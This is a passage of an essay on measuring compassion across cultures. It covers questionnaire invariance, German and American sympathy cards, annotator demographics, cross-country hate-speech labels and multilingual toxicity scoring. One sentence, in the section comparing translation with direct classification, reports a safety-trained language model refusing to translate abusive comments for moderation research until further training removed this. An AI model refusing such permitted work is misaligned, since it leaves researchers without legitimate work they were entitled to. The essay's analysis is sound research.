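- feeling for the person who is suffering
- tolerating the uncomfortable feelings this brings up
- acting, or being motivated to act, to relieve the suffering.

The Sussex-Oxford Compassion Scales measure these five elements. The developers interviewed 22 researchers and teachers of mindfulness and compassion from six continents, who produced 155 statements about compassion for others and 101 about compassion for oneself. After several rounds of cuts, 1,017 health care workers answered the remaining statements. In each set, the developers kept the four statements with the highest loadings on each element, leaving 20 about others and 20 about oneself. Although the interviewees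 came from around the world, they shared an interest in contemplative practice, and the final selection was based on the answers of one profession.

A written condolence rarely shows all five elements. "I am so sorry for your loss" recognizes suffering and states a feeling. "I hope this is your last sorrow" recognizes suffering and wishes for an end to it, which comes closest to the fifth element. Neither sentence presents grief as universal or shows whether the writer can bear discomfort. The bridging dataset's definition of compassion doesn't mention universality or tolerance of discomfort either. So even in English, a compassion classifier measures only part of what these scales measure.

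Condolences express compassion for someone else, whereas most of the cross-cultural data concern self-compassion, which is how kindly people treat themselves when they fail or suffer. Brophy and colleagues note that studies have often found only weak or insignificant correlations between the two, although the Sussex-Oxford developers found a medium one. *Assessing Compassion in Korean Population* (Kim and Seo, 2021) cites a comparison of Australians and Singaporeans which suggests that collectivist norms may hinder people from expressing compassion towards others but make self-compassion easier.

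### Self-compassion questionnaires across countries

Researchers usually measure self-compassion with the Self-Compassion Scale, which the psychologist Kristin Neff published in 2003. People rate 26 statements from 1 (almost never) to 5 (almost always). The statements cover three compassionate responses to one's own troubles, each paired with its opposite: self-kindness and self-judgment, common humanity and isolation, and mindfulness and over-identification (being consumed by one's failings). A typical common-humanity statement is "I try to see my failings as part of the human condition."

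The most favourable evidence comes from 10,997 people in 15 countries, who answered in 12 languages. The analysis used a flexible factor model, in which each answer can reflect overall self-compassion, the component its statement belongs to and, to a small extent, the other five components. *Psychometric validation and measurement invariance of the self-compassion scale-short form* (Büyüköksüz, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller test of 12 of the statements with 545 students in Türkiye and 125 adults in the United States. The table gives the comparative fit index (CFI) at each level of invariance.

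| Level | Full scale, 12 languages | Short form, Türkiye and United States |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.990 | 0.965 |
| Metric | 0.980 | 0.963 |
| Scalar | 0.966 | 0.958 |
| Strict | 0.957 | 0.953 |

In the 12-language comparison, the CFI fell by 0.014 at the scalar step, more than the usual limit of about 0.01. The analysts accepted scalar invariance anyway, because two other measures of fit stayed within their limits and because the CFI rule comes mostly from simulations with only a few groups. That decision is defensible, but comparisons of averages depend on scalar invariance. Korean speakers averaged more than one standard deviation above English speakers, which surprised the analysts because researchers generally think that Confucian traditions encourage self-criticism. The Korean sample was also unusual, since it consisted mostly of older adults studying at an online university.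 The gap could reflect a real difference in self-compassion, the unusual sample or a different use of the rating scale, and the borderline scalar result can't rule out the last of these.

The choice of samples matters more, because the analysts left out their data from China and Japan, where they couldn't estimate their model properly. The finding of invariance therefore doesn't cover two of the countries where the scale's structure is most in doubt. Yeoh and Barlas (2026) report in *Self-compassion in context* that the six-component structure has replicated inconsistently across cultures, including in samples from Japan and China. In one Chinese version, according to Büyüköksüz and colleagues, the positive statements formed three factors as expected, but the negative ones merged into one.

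The comparison between Türkiye and the United States passed every step, but it was a weak test. Turkish respondents outnumbered Americans by more than four to one, so a difference in how the Americans answered would have had limited effect on the overall fit. The Americans were also 12 years older on average and came from a professional association's mailing list. They answered online, while the Turkish students answered face to face. Even the least constrained model fitted only moderately, with a root mean square error of approximation (a measure of misfit) of 0.085. Büyüköksüz and colleagues count values below 0.06 as good. They included the Americans as extra evidence for the Turkish translation and list the small sample as a limitation.

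In *Self-Compassion Around the World*, Swami, Tran and colleagues tested the short form across 65 nations and 40 languages. They concluded that a stable two-factor version may be possible, but that people probably understand self-compassion differently across nations and languages.

Some of the disagreement about the number of factors must come from the samples and the models analysts choose, rather than from culture. Researchers have found both six-factor and two-factor structures in Spain, and also in Portuguese versions of the full scale.

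Montero-Marin, Kuyken and colleagues (2018) took a different approach in *Self-Compassion and Cultural Values*. They asked how closely self-kindness, common humanity and mindfulness go together in 11 countries, after removing the effect of positive or negative wording. Their method doesn't allow a test of invariance, but it addresses an earlier question, namely whether the parts belong to one whole. Among 4,124 undergraduates, the variance that the three components shared was:

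| Country | Shared variance |
|---|---|
| Chile | 1% |
| United States | 2% |
| Brazil | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 39% |
| Egypt | 48% |
| Saudi Arabia | 61% |
| Iran | 63% |
| Greece | 65% |
| South Korea | 69% |
| Spain | 72% |
| Japan | 82% |

If these figures are right, a total score has a clear meaning in Japan and almost none in Chile, where someone who is kind to herself is no more likely than anyone else to see her failures as part of being human. But the American and British students filled in the same English questionnaire. Chile and Spain also share a language, and the gap between them is nearly as wide as the gap across the whole study. Either culture matters strongly even within one language, or estimates from a few hundred students are unstable. Montero-Marin and colleagues also compared their results with national scores for cultural values, such as how far a society allows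 people to indulge their desires. Two of the 18 correlations were significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about one.

Their result for the negative statements is more consistent. In all 11 countries, answers to statements about self-judgment, isolation and over-identification depended more on a general tendency to agree or disagree with negative wording than on the component the statement was supposed to measure. In Korea, this tendency accounted for 51 percent of the variance and the components for 3 percent. Harshness seems not to be simply the opposite of kindness. The same may be true of text, in which case a low toxicity score is poor evidence of compassion.

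The six-component structure of self-compassion has failed in Japan, even though the components correlate more strongly there than anywhere else in the study. The correlations may be so strong that a model has trouble separating the components. *Development of the Japanese Version of the State Self-Compassion Scale (SSCS-J)* (Miyagawa, Tóth-Király and colleagues, 2022) tested a related questionnaire, which measures how people respond to one particular bad event. A model with a single overall factor fitted the answers of two Japanese samples, of 596 and 474 people, very well. The Japanese evidence shows that a structure found in one country can't be assumed to hold in another, but it doesn't show that self-compassion is a foreign idea in Japan.

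Tests of invariance also check only the statements on the questionnaire, so a questionnaire can pass in every group even if it leaves out an important part of self-compassion. Yeoh and Barlas interviewed ten Indonesian and Filipino domestic workers in Singapore, who connected self-compassion with self-worth. For these workers, it included telling an employer what they wanted, leaving a bad household, and resisting pressure to send more money home. Yeoh and Barlas also cite a study of cancer nurses in Türkiye, who described being a "good mother" to oneself. The questionnaire's 26 statements are about how people handle painful thoughts and feelings and contain little about standing up to an employer.

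### Compassion for other people

The scales of compassion for others are closer to what a classifier is supposed to measure, but there is less evidence about them. Kim and Seo gave a Korean translation of the Sussex-Oxford scales to 850 adults. As in the original, the five elements appeared as five factors under one overall factor. The fit was acceptable by the standard Kim and Seo used but not impressive (CFI of about 0.91). Brophy and colleagues found the same structure among 384 French speakers. They also translated the Compassionate Engagement and Action Scales, but two of the three parts needed a different structure in French.

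These results suggest that the five elements correlate with one another in Korean and French as well as in English. Neither study tested whether loadings or intercepts are equal across languages, so the results don't show that a Korean score of 70 means the same as a French score of 70.

Kim and Seo compared Korean men with Korean women and did not find full scalar invariance. On the scale of compassion for others, they had to let two of the 20 statements have different intercepts for men and women. One intercept was 4.06 for women and 3.91 for men, and the other was 3.28 for women and 3.47 for men. These differences are small on a five-point scale and would partly cancel out in a total because they run in opposite directions, but they arose between people who share a language and a country.

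*The Cultural Shaping of Compassion*, a review by Koopmann-Holm and Tsai, describes a widely used empathy questionnaire that separates "perspective taking", the tendency to adopt another person's point of view, from "empathic concern", the tendency to feel for others. English speakers' answers form two factors, but answers in a Chinese study formed only one. The annotators of the bridging dataset disagreed about this same distinction. A stricter English definition that chose one of the two might therefore make a distinction that Chinese readers would find unnatural.

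### The case for a common core

Much of the best evidence that compassion is universal doesn't depend on questionnaires. According to the same review, people in different cultures feel sympathy for similar reasons, above all when someone suffers from causes beyond their control. German, Israeli, Indonesian and Malaysian children who saw someone sad about losing a treasured toy raised their inner eyebrows and spoke softly. In both North America and Brazil, children who felt more sympathy also reported more helping. In Spain and the United States, people tried to convey emotions by touching another participant's arm, without seeing or speaking to them. They conveyed sympathy by patting and then stroking, and the participants they touched in both countries could tell it from anger, fear, disgust, surprise, love and gratitude.

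The similarities appear in children and in gestures that require no translation, so they are hard to attribute to shared vocabulary. Some questionnaires also keep their structure across many languages. Because such different kinds of evidence agree, compassion probably has a common core: people everywhere notice suffering, are moved by it and want to relieve it.

However, most of this evidence concerns what triggers compassion and what it leads people to do, and agreement weakens when researchers judge particular acts. In 23 countries, one team staged situations where a stranger needed help, such as a blind person trying to cross a street. People helped more often in Brazil and Costa Rica than in Singapore and Malaysia. Koopmann-Holm and Tsai object that helping a blind person across the road isn't necessarily the compassionate choice everywhere. Where people prize independence, it might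 be kinder to ask first whether the person wants help, so a count of helpful acts measures compassion partly by one culture's idea of good manners.

### Sympathy cards in Germany and the United States

Written sympathy has the same problem, and the best evidence comes from greeting cards. Koopmann-Holm and Tsai (2014) compared Germans and Americans in the four studies of *Focusing on the negative*. According to Stanford News (2015), 525 university students took part.

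The researchers began with what they call avoided negative affect, or how much people *want* to avoid feeling bad, as opposed to how bad they actually feel. European Americans wanted to avoid negative feelings more than Germans did. According to the British Psychological Society's account, the two groups experienced emotions at similar rates, so they differed mainly in their attitude to negative feelings.

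Next, the researchers analysed more than 700 cards. Koopmann-Holm (2013) describes the procedure in *The negative feelings that people want to avoid*, the dissertation behind the paper. She obtained American cards from Hallmark and German cards from four companies. Coders rated the cards by hand, and a computer program counted emotional words. The American cards had more positive and less negative content. *Cultural Scripts of Traumatic Stress* reports that the German cards were more likely to acknowledge grief and show images of death, and less likely to show living things.

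Because card companies rather than senders write these texts, the third study asked students how comfortable they would feel sending different cards. Americans were less comfortable than Germans sending mainly negative cards, such as one that read "words will not lighten a heavy heart". Differences in how much the students wanted to avoid negative feelings statistically accounted for this gap.

That is only a correlation, and the two countries differ in many other ways, so in the last study the researchers tried to change people's attitude toward negative feelings. They randomly assigned Americans and Germans to push negative feelings away or pull them closer, then asked them to choose a card for an acquaintance whose father had just died. In both countries, people who had pushed negative feelings away were less likely to choose a negative card. Koopmann-Holm concluded that this attitude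 at least partly drives the difference in how people respond to suffering.

Readers, as well as writers, differ across cultures in what they consider compassionate. *What constitutes a compassionate response?* (2021) asked 152 Americans and 315 Germans how comforting they would find different responses. *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* (Hernandez, Llerena and colleagues, 2025) reviews this line of research and reports that Americans consider cards that focus on the positive more compassionate than cards that focus on the negative, while Germans consider the opposite true.

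This is worse for a classifier than unequal intercepts or loadings, because the order of the texts reverses between groups. Unequal intercepts or loadings would still leave each group's texts in the right order. Suppose a classifier learns from American readers to score a card about comforting memories 0.8 and a card about a heavy heart 0.5 (both numbers are invented). It then ranks the two cards in the wrong order for German readers, and adding a constant to the German scores or multiplying them by a positive number can't fix that.

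The pattern also appears outside Germany and in tasks that don't involve cards. Hernandez and colleagues asked people in Mexico and the United States to pick the images that most resembled a compassionate face, then combined each group's choices into composite images. The Mexican composites looked sadder and less happy than the American ones. Mexicans also put more weight on sharing the other person's emotion when they described a compassionate response in their own words. In earlier studies that Hernandez and colleagues review, Chinese and German participants pictured a compassionate face as more negative than positive, while Ecuadorians pictured it as about equally negative and positive. So cultures don't divide neatly into East and West, and a correction that worked for German might not work for Ecuadorian Spanish.

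People also describe suffering differently across cultures, which affects the first of the five elements. Hernandez and colleagues describe *pena*, a feeling like sorrow or affliction that is prominent in Quito and often arises when someone's feelings aren't returned. In *The Effectiveness of Somatization in Communicating Distress*, Korean readers felt more sympathy for accounts of distress that mentioned physical symptoms than for those that named only emotions, while American readers felt about the same for both. A model that takes both a post and its reply as input, as EPITOME's models do, could fail to detect suffering that a Korean writer describes as a tight chest, and then misclassify a reply that responds to it.

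### A shared disposition can produce different texts

The card studies separate disposition from expression, which a questionnaire can't do. Disposition is a person's tendency to care about suffering and want to relieve it, and expression is what the person then says or writes. Two people with the same disposition can follow different conventions when they write. Koopmann-Holm and Tsai add a third part, the conception of compassion, or the feelings, thoughts and behaviour that people regard as compassionate. The card ratings suggest that Germans and Americans differ in their conceptions of compassion as well as in their writing habits.

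A small model shows why an invariant questionnaire doesn't make a text score invariant. Let ξ be how much a writer cares, from 0 to 1. Suppose that Germans and Americans who care equally give the same answers on a questionnaire, so the questionnaire is invariant. When they write condolences, however, the share of uplifting content is 0.3 + 0.5ξ for Americans and 0.1 + 0.5ξ for Germans. A classifier that learned from American readers scores every text by one rule, 0.2 plus 0.8 times the uplifting share. Substituting the first formulas into the second gives:

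American writers: score = 0.44 + 0.40ξ

German writers: score = 0.28 + 0.40ξ

When both writers have the same disposition, ξ = 0.5, the American scores 0.64 and the German scores 0.48. The German would need ξ = 0.9 to match the American's score. The classifier treats identical words identically, so the gap comes entirely from different conventions for expressing feeling in writing.

Whether a compassion classifier scores a German text too low or too high depends on the scoring rule. A classifier trained on EPITOME's scale for interpretations, on which a text scores higher if it names what the other person is going through, might give the German card about the heavy heart the higher score.

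The Self-Compassion Scale's problems in China and Japan don't prove that a text classifier would fail there. People in different cultures may use a five-point rating scale or group statements about themselves differently, and still agree on which of two condolences is kinder. Questionnaire results, good or bad, are evidence about a person's disposition, so evidence about the text has to come from people in each culture reading the texts.

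If there is a common core, a coarse classifier is more likely to capture it than a fine-grained one. The German and American cards both acknowledge a death and try to comfort the bereaved, so readers in both countries would probably agree that each card shows some compassion and that an insult shows none. They disagree about which card shows more. A platform that only needs to distinguish condolences from insults may be able to use one classifier in both countries, but a platform that ranks condolences by compassion has to decide whose idea of compassion to use.

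## Whose judgements the training labels record

When developers hire annotators, they decide, knowingly or not, whose idea of compassion a classifier will learn. The bridging dataset is a useful example because Schmer-Galunder and colleagues describe in detail how they found, trained and paid its annotators.

### How seven people labelled the bridging dataset

The 11,973 comments came from Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments posted on news sites between 2015 and 2017. Compassion and the other attributes are rare in such comments, so the team first scored them with a proprietary model and used the scores to select a set with more examples of each attribute. This saved money, but it also let the model's errors affect which comments were selected. If the model gave low scores to condolences phrased as wishes, few of them would have reached the annotators, and careful labelling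 couldn't have made up for their absence.

The team started with more than 20 candidate attributes and tried them out in two pilot studies on Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research. In each pilot, 40 crowdworkers rated more than 200 posts, with about five ratings per post. The team measured how well the raters agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

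Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If annotators use the compassion tag 20 percent of the time, two answers picked at random from the whole dataset will differ 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If two answers about the *same* comment differ at half that rate, 16 percent of the time, alpha is 0.5.

In the first pilot, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 across attributes. The team rewrote the definitions, and in the second pilot alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.43. These results helped them choose the final six attributes.

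For the dataset itself, the researchers replaced anonymous crowdworkers with part-time staff from an agency. They interviewed each candidate for 30 minutes, asking them to think aloud while labelling examples, and looked for relevant work experience, high proficiency in English and an ability to explain a choice clearly. The paper describes two groups of four annotators but elsewhere counts seven, the number who answered a demographic survey at the end.

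Each group had three 90-minute training sessions. The team revised the official definitions in response to the annotators' feedback, then kept them fixed. The annotators worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks and met a researcher online every week to discuss difficult posts and see figures on their recent work. One group worked fast and agreed well, so the team raised its pay from $15 to $18 an hour and its minimum speed to 40 posts an hour, which allows 90 seconds to judge each post on six attributes.

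All seven annotators who answered the survey were born in North America and lived in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area of Minnesota. All had a university degree and lived alone. Six were under 40. Six described themselves as liberal, and the seventh preferred not to say. They were more varied in gender (three men, two women and two non-binary people) and in ethnicity (three white, one Asian, one African American, one not listed and one who preferred not to say).

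The annotators' final alpha for compassion was 0.442, the second lowest of the six attributes. If they applied the tag to 20 percent of comments, two annotators would have disagreed about roughly 18 percent of all comments. Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Crowdworkers who had labelled an earlier set of comments from a written template, without discussion, reached only 0.217. The two sets contained different comments, which may explain part of the improvement. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues noticed that alpha for compassion fell in periods when the comments were more toxic and contained little compassion.

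### Why agreement is not validity

If the annotators adopted a rule that a condolence counts as compassionate only when the writer names a feeling, they would all tag "I am so sorry for your loss" and none would tag "I hope this is your last sorrow." Their agreement on these two messages would be perfect, but only because they had narrowed the construct to one way of expressing sympathy. Anyone who looked only at alpha, the measure of agreement, would conclude that the labels had improved.

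Nobody has reported that rule, but the annotators did develop their own rules. One wrote afterwards that annotators had to devise "more specific attribute definitions" as the project went on. A classifier trained on their labels would learn these working definitions, which may differ from the published one. The team also calculated each annotator's contribution to alpha every week, and raised one group's pay partly for good agreement. An annotator with an unusual but consistent idea of compassion would have lowered alpha. Annotators therefore had an incentive to conform, though there is no evidence that anyone changed a label for this reason.

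The team also asked annotators to consider what the comment's author felt and intended, instead of imposing their own feelings. An annotator can do this for the Persian condolence only if they know that the wish is a conventional expression of sympathy. One annotator reported similar difficulty with comments that assumed knowledge of Canadian politics or Catholic teachings.

In reply to the worry about narrowing, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues cite the philosopher Sally Haslanger for the view that several observers in different social positions can be more objective than one. They doubt that having annotators work alone is the best way to achieve that objectivity. In a discussion, someone who missed a joke or a local reference can learn from a colleague who caught it. One annotator said that an Asian-American background helped with comments about Hawaii and Japan.

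This is a good argument for discussion. Crowdworkers who label alone also have cultural assumptions, and nobody asks them to explain those assumptions. But the benefit of discussion depends on how different the participants are. Seven residents of one metropolitan area could correct many of each other's misreadings of North American news comments, but probably none of them could have explained a Persian condolence. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues list the lack of other cultures and political views as a limitation.

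Asking the person who received the message is a better check than agreement between raters. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared outside ratings of supportive conversations with the support seekers' own reports of whether they felt, for example, understood or cared for. Trained experts matched those reports less closely than crowdworkers did, with a median weighted kappa of 0.11 compared with 0.33 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The support seekers mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7, which probably counted against stricter raters.

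### When people in several countries judge the same texts

Researchers can test for cultural differences directly by giving the same texts to annotators in different countries. They have done this mostly with offensive language and hate speech. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries judge the offensiveness of 4,554 English comments from Jigsaw's datasets. Judgements differed substantially between regions, and some comments received opposite labels. Judgements also varied with annotators' individual moral values, so people within a region did not all judge alike.

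In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the disagreement is due to country. They collected five judgements per post on 1,580 posts in each of five countries (Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States) and used the majority vote in each country as that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2 percent of posts.

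That figure makes the cultural effect look bigger than it is, because any two panels of five people will disagree about some posts. To measure this, Lee and colleagues pooled the 25 judgements of each post and drew random panels of five from the pool. Two random panels agreed on about 81 percent of posts, and panels from two different countries agreed on 78.8 percent on average, so most of the disagreement between countries is roughly what any two small panels would show. Some of the random panels' disagreement was also cultural, because they mixed all five countries. Country matters more for particular pairs. Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7 percent of posts, more than the random panels did, while Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74.0 percent, far less than the random panels did.

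Singapore's labels differed most from the others, and Singapore was the only country where Lee and colleagues recruited through a platform called Tictag. The platform may explain part of the gap. But platform can't be the deciding factor in every comparison, because British and American annotators were recruited through different platforms and still agreed better than random panels did.

Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the disputed posts and found that sarcasm was the most common source of disagreement, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. Sarcasm would also make compassion harder to label, since "so sorry for your loss" can be a taunt to a football fan whose team has lost. But the labels for many of the posts also depended on local slurs or hostility to a local minority. Compassion labels depend less on these, so the gaps may not be the same size for compassion.

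There is less evidence on the positive qualities. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues cite *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (2013) in support of their "respect" attribute. Its corpus contains over 10,000 requests, each rated for politeness by five annotators, all living in the United States. A later politeness dataset in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) covers 3,718 emails and includes the annotators' backgrounds, so other researchers can compare groups. In a pilot, its alpha was 0.43, almost the same as for compassion in the bridging dataset.

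Readers who share a language can still disagree about how strong a word is. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) showed short scenes to 23 British and 26 American participants, who rated how strongly the speaker felt. The British participants read "very" as stronger than the Americans did, and "quite" as weaker, though "quite" differed only with negative words such as "concerned". A British annotator might therefore see less concern than an American in "I'm quite concerned about you." The samples were small, and in a second experiment, where a narrator replaced the speaker, the difference for "quite" remained but the difference for "very" disappeared.

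The most relevant recent study, *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), translated into Chinese a questionnaire with ten statements about a system's empathy, such as "The system sympathized with me." An English and a Chinese sample, 400 people in total, rated the same scenarios. The questionnaire passed tests of configural, metric and scalar invariance. The two samples gave similar ratings to a system's empathic behaviour, but the Chinese participants rated unempathic behaviour substantially higher than the English sample did.

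If the same holds for written messages, annotators in the two countries should agree about clearly warm replies and disagree about neutral ones. This fits the idea of a common core. However, the Chinese participants may have avoided the bottom of the scale, and a scalar test can miss a habit that affects responses to every statement.

### Separating the annotator from the text

When two groups give different labels, one group may be stricter about everything, or the groups may differ only over certain texts. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, told these cases apart in a collection of 50,000 social media comments. About 10,000 annotators had rated the comments on ten items related to hate speech, including respect, insult and violence. Sachdeva and colleagues used a many-facet Rasch model, which treats the annotator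 as one of several influences on a rating:

log[pₖ / pₖ₋₁] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that an annotator gives a comment the rating k on an item, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower rating. θ is how hateful the comment is. δ is the difficulty of the item, which is higher for "genocide" than for "disrespect" because fewer comments are that extreme. α (not Krippendorff's alpha) is the annotator's severity, and a more severe annotator is less likely to give high ratings. τₖ is the difficulty of moving up from k − 1 to k.

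Suppose θ − δ − τₖ equals 1. An annotator with severity 0 then chooses the higher of the two neighbouring ratings 73 percent of the time, and an annotator with severity 1 chooses it 50 percent of the time. But the first annotator would also choose it 50 percent of the time for a milder comment, with θ one unit lower. So a single rating can't show whether the comment is mild or the annotator is severe. The model can separate the two using many ratings, because a severe annotator rates the same comments lower than other people do, while a mild comment gets lower ratings from everyone.

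Differences in annotators' severity don't distort comparisons between texts if every text gets the same mix of annotators. The bigger concern is that an annotator's severity may depend on the kind of text. Statisticians call this differential rater functioning, which is DIF applied to people instead of questions. Sachdeva and colleagues looked for it in three ways.

They first fitted the model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, and compared each annotator's severity in the two sets. The median Black annotator's odds of choosing the higher rating were 1.42 times as large when the comment targeted Black people, while the median white annotator's were 0.97 times as large. With a ratio of 1.42, an annotator who would choose the higher rating half the time for a comment about white people would choose it 59 percent of the time for an equally hateful comment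 about Black people. Annotators within each group varied widely, and liberals also differed from conservatives.

Next, they fitted one model to both sets and gave each annotator a separate adjustment for each target group. For most annotators the adjustment did not differ significantly from zero, but the minority who clearly leaned one way showed the same pattern. Lastly, they estimated an adjustment for each combination of annotator race and target race, using eight racial identities for each. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators all gave significantly higher ratings to comments about their own group. Latinx annotators did not, although the data included many of them.

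Krippendorff's alpha was about the same among Black annotators, among white annotators and in the whole pool. It had not revealed these differences between the groups, because two groups can be equally consistent internally and still differ from each other.

Sachdeva and colleagues call these differences "sensitivities" rather than "bias" because there is no correct rating to be biased against. They also argue that annotators from the majority should be trained to come closer to the minority's sensitivity. That is an ethical judgement about whose experience should count. It may be persuasive, but the model shows only that the groups differ.

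The same distinction applies to compassion. In *The Effectiveness of Somatization in Communicating Distress*, American readers reported more sympathy overall than Korean readers did, which resembles a difference in severity. But the Koreans responded more strongly to physical symptoms, and correcting for severity would not remove that effect because it depends on what the text describes.

Reversals like the one over sympathy cards are harder still. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), which introduced the collection that Sachdeva and colleagues used, describes removing annotators whose labels seemed poor, based partly on how well they fitted the model. This is a sensible way to guard against people who click at random, but a lone German in an American pool who kept preferring the card about grief would also fit the model badly, and the same procedure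 might discard those labels as noise.

The model also measures an annotator's severity only relative to the other annotators. If the whole pool undervalues condolences phrased as wishes, the model will give those condolences a low θ. This is the same matching problem, and no analysis of the seven Minnesotans' labels could solve it.

### What averaging does to a minority reading

Developers usually combine several judgements into one label by averaging them or taking a majority vote. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, object that the combined label does not record who held which view or why. Combining judgements can also rank texts in an order that a minority would reject. The table gives invented figures for the share of annotators who call each of the two kinds of sympathy card compassionate.

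| Card | Group A | Group B | Average, 80% A and 20% B | Average, half A and half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting memories | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| A heavy heart | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

When eight in ten annotators come from group A, the average puts the card about comforting memories well ahead, although group B strongly prefers the other one. The order changes only if group B supplies more than 44 percent of the annotators. A balanced pool hides the disagreement, because the two cards then score 0.65 and 0.70, which looks like near-indifference even though each group sees a large difference. Majority voting can erase the minority's view completely. If everyone in B and nobody in A finds a text compassionate, the original pool labels it "not compassionate" by eight votes to two.

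Alternatively, a developer can keep the groups' labels separate and train one classifier per group, or a shared model with a separate output for each. The card about a heavy heart would then get two scores, 0.5 and 0.9, and a platform could use the one that suits the reader. It could also promote only texts that score at least 0.6 in both groups, in which case it would promote neither card. The developer still has to choose how to use the scores, but keeping them separate makes that choice explicit.

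Separate models need more labels, because two annotators from group B give only a very coarse label for that group. Someone also has to decide what counts as a group. Lee and colleagues point out that people of different ethnicities within Singapore may judge differently. Arzberger and colleagues asked 30 crowdworkers which parts of their background had influenced their judgements of whether short texts were fair, and the answers varied from text to text. Dividing annotators by nationality may therefore suit condolences but not some other texts.

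Lee and colleagues tried the cheaper option of telling a late-2023 version of GPT-4 which country to judge for, and its match with the Singaporean labels did not improve. Without a country in the prompt, it matched the American labels on 80.6 percent of posts and the Singaporean labels on 74.7 percent. When they asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", the match with the Singaporean labels fell slightly, to 73.3 percent. Current models are far more capable and may do better, but a developer can find out only by collecting labels from Singaporeans. The bridging dataset has labels from only one culture, so anyone who wants a Persian or German score for its comments must likewise first collect labels from Persian or German readers.

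## How scores change from one language to another

Labels from Persian or German readers cost money, so developers often try to reuse a classifier trained on English labels. One way is to build the classifier on a multilingual language model, which has already been trained on text in many languages, and hope that what it learns from the English labels carries over to Persian. The other is to translate the Persian text into English and score the translation.

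The first method can fail because the model handles Persian poorly, or because it responds to something in Persian text that has nothing to do with compassion. The second can fail because translation loses meaning before the text reaches the classifier. For example, a Persian speaker recognizes the original of "I hope this is your last sorrow" as a standard condolence, but the English translation on its own looks like an odd remark about the future.

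### Which method works better

For toxicity, translating comments into English first often works better than classifying them in the original language. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in 17 languages, using ready-made classifiers and translation systems. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and English classifier separated toxic from non-toxic comments better than the best general classifier working directly in the language. Having more combinations to choose from helped translation, but it still did better in 12 of the 16 when both methods used the same multilingual classifier. It did better in only three of seven languages when the direct classifier was trained on the same kind of comments as the test. So labels in the original language are usually worth having where they exist.

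Translation helped more when it was accurate and when the language had more web text, so it helped least for the languages that most lack their own classifiers. A safety-trained language model sometimes refused to translate abusive comments, but extra training on translation data fixed every refusal that annotators checked. Condolences should rarely cause refusals, but replies to someone who describes abuse or suicidal thoughts might.

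*TyDiP* (Srinivasan and Choi, 2022) tested the multilingual method on politeness, which is closer to compassion, using 500 labelled examples in each of nine languages. Models trained only on English labels did fairly well in the other languages, though clearly worse than people.

None of these results shows that scores are comparable between languages. Bell and colleagues used the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores within each language. A classifier could rank German comments and English comments perfectly when each language is ranked separately, and still give every German comment a higher score than an equally toxic English one.

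### Why German tweets looked more toxic

Perspective, the Jigsaw service that also produced the compassion scores, showed an early sign of this problem. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch ran 198 phrases through the service in English, French and German for *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*. A harmless comment containing the phrase "my story, as a gay man" scored 30 percent for toxicity in English, 71 percent in German and 5 percent in French. AlgorithmWatch thought different training data probably explained the gap. One comment can't show whether German scores are too high in general or whether the German word for "gay" appeared mostly as an insult in the training data.

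In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) studied German on a much larger scale, using three datasets. The first was a random sample of 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries, including about 733,000 from Austria, Germany and Switzerland. The second contained 1.2 million German and 1.5 million Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The third contained the summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia pages that exist in both German and English. The table gives the median toxicity scores for the tweets.

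| Comparison | German | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Random tweets: German-speaking countries and the other countries | 0.075 | 0.023 |
| Vaccine tweets: German and Italian | 0.132 | 0.026 |
| Vaccine tweets: German originals and their English translations | 0.132 | 0.012 |

The first two rows could simply mean that German speakers are ruder on Twitter. The Wikipedia summaries make that less likely, because the German summaries also scored higher than the English ones, and encyclopedia entries are not rude in either language. The third row compares texts that are supposed to have the same content, but machine translation might have removed swearwords and slang.

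To check this, Nogara and colleagues compared a random sample of 10,000 tweets with their translations. The German originals scored 0.085 higher at the median than their translations. For Italian tweets, the difference was no more than about 0.01 in either direction. If the translation software generally removed toxicity, the Italian tweets should have scored lower after translation too. They also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English and found a similar gap between the two versions. This is their best check because it compares two machine translations of the same tweets, but they report no numbers for it.

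In German, a handful of values, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10 percent of all scores, while the scores in the other languages formed a smooth curve. Umlauts were not the cause, because the repeated values also appeared in German tweets without umlauts and did not appear in Swedish, which uses some of the same letters. Two off-the-shelf classifiers could not predict from a tweet's words whether it would get one of these values.

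The spikes must come from a fault in the model, because a cultural difference in rudeness could raise German scores but could not give thousands of unrelated tweets the same score to the eighth decimal. The same fault may not have caused the whole gap, since most German tweets did not get one of these values, and nobody outside Jigsaw could inspect the model to check.

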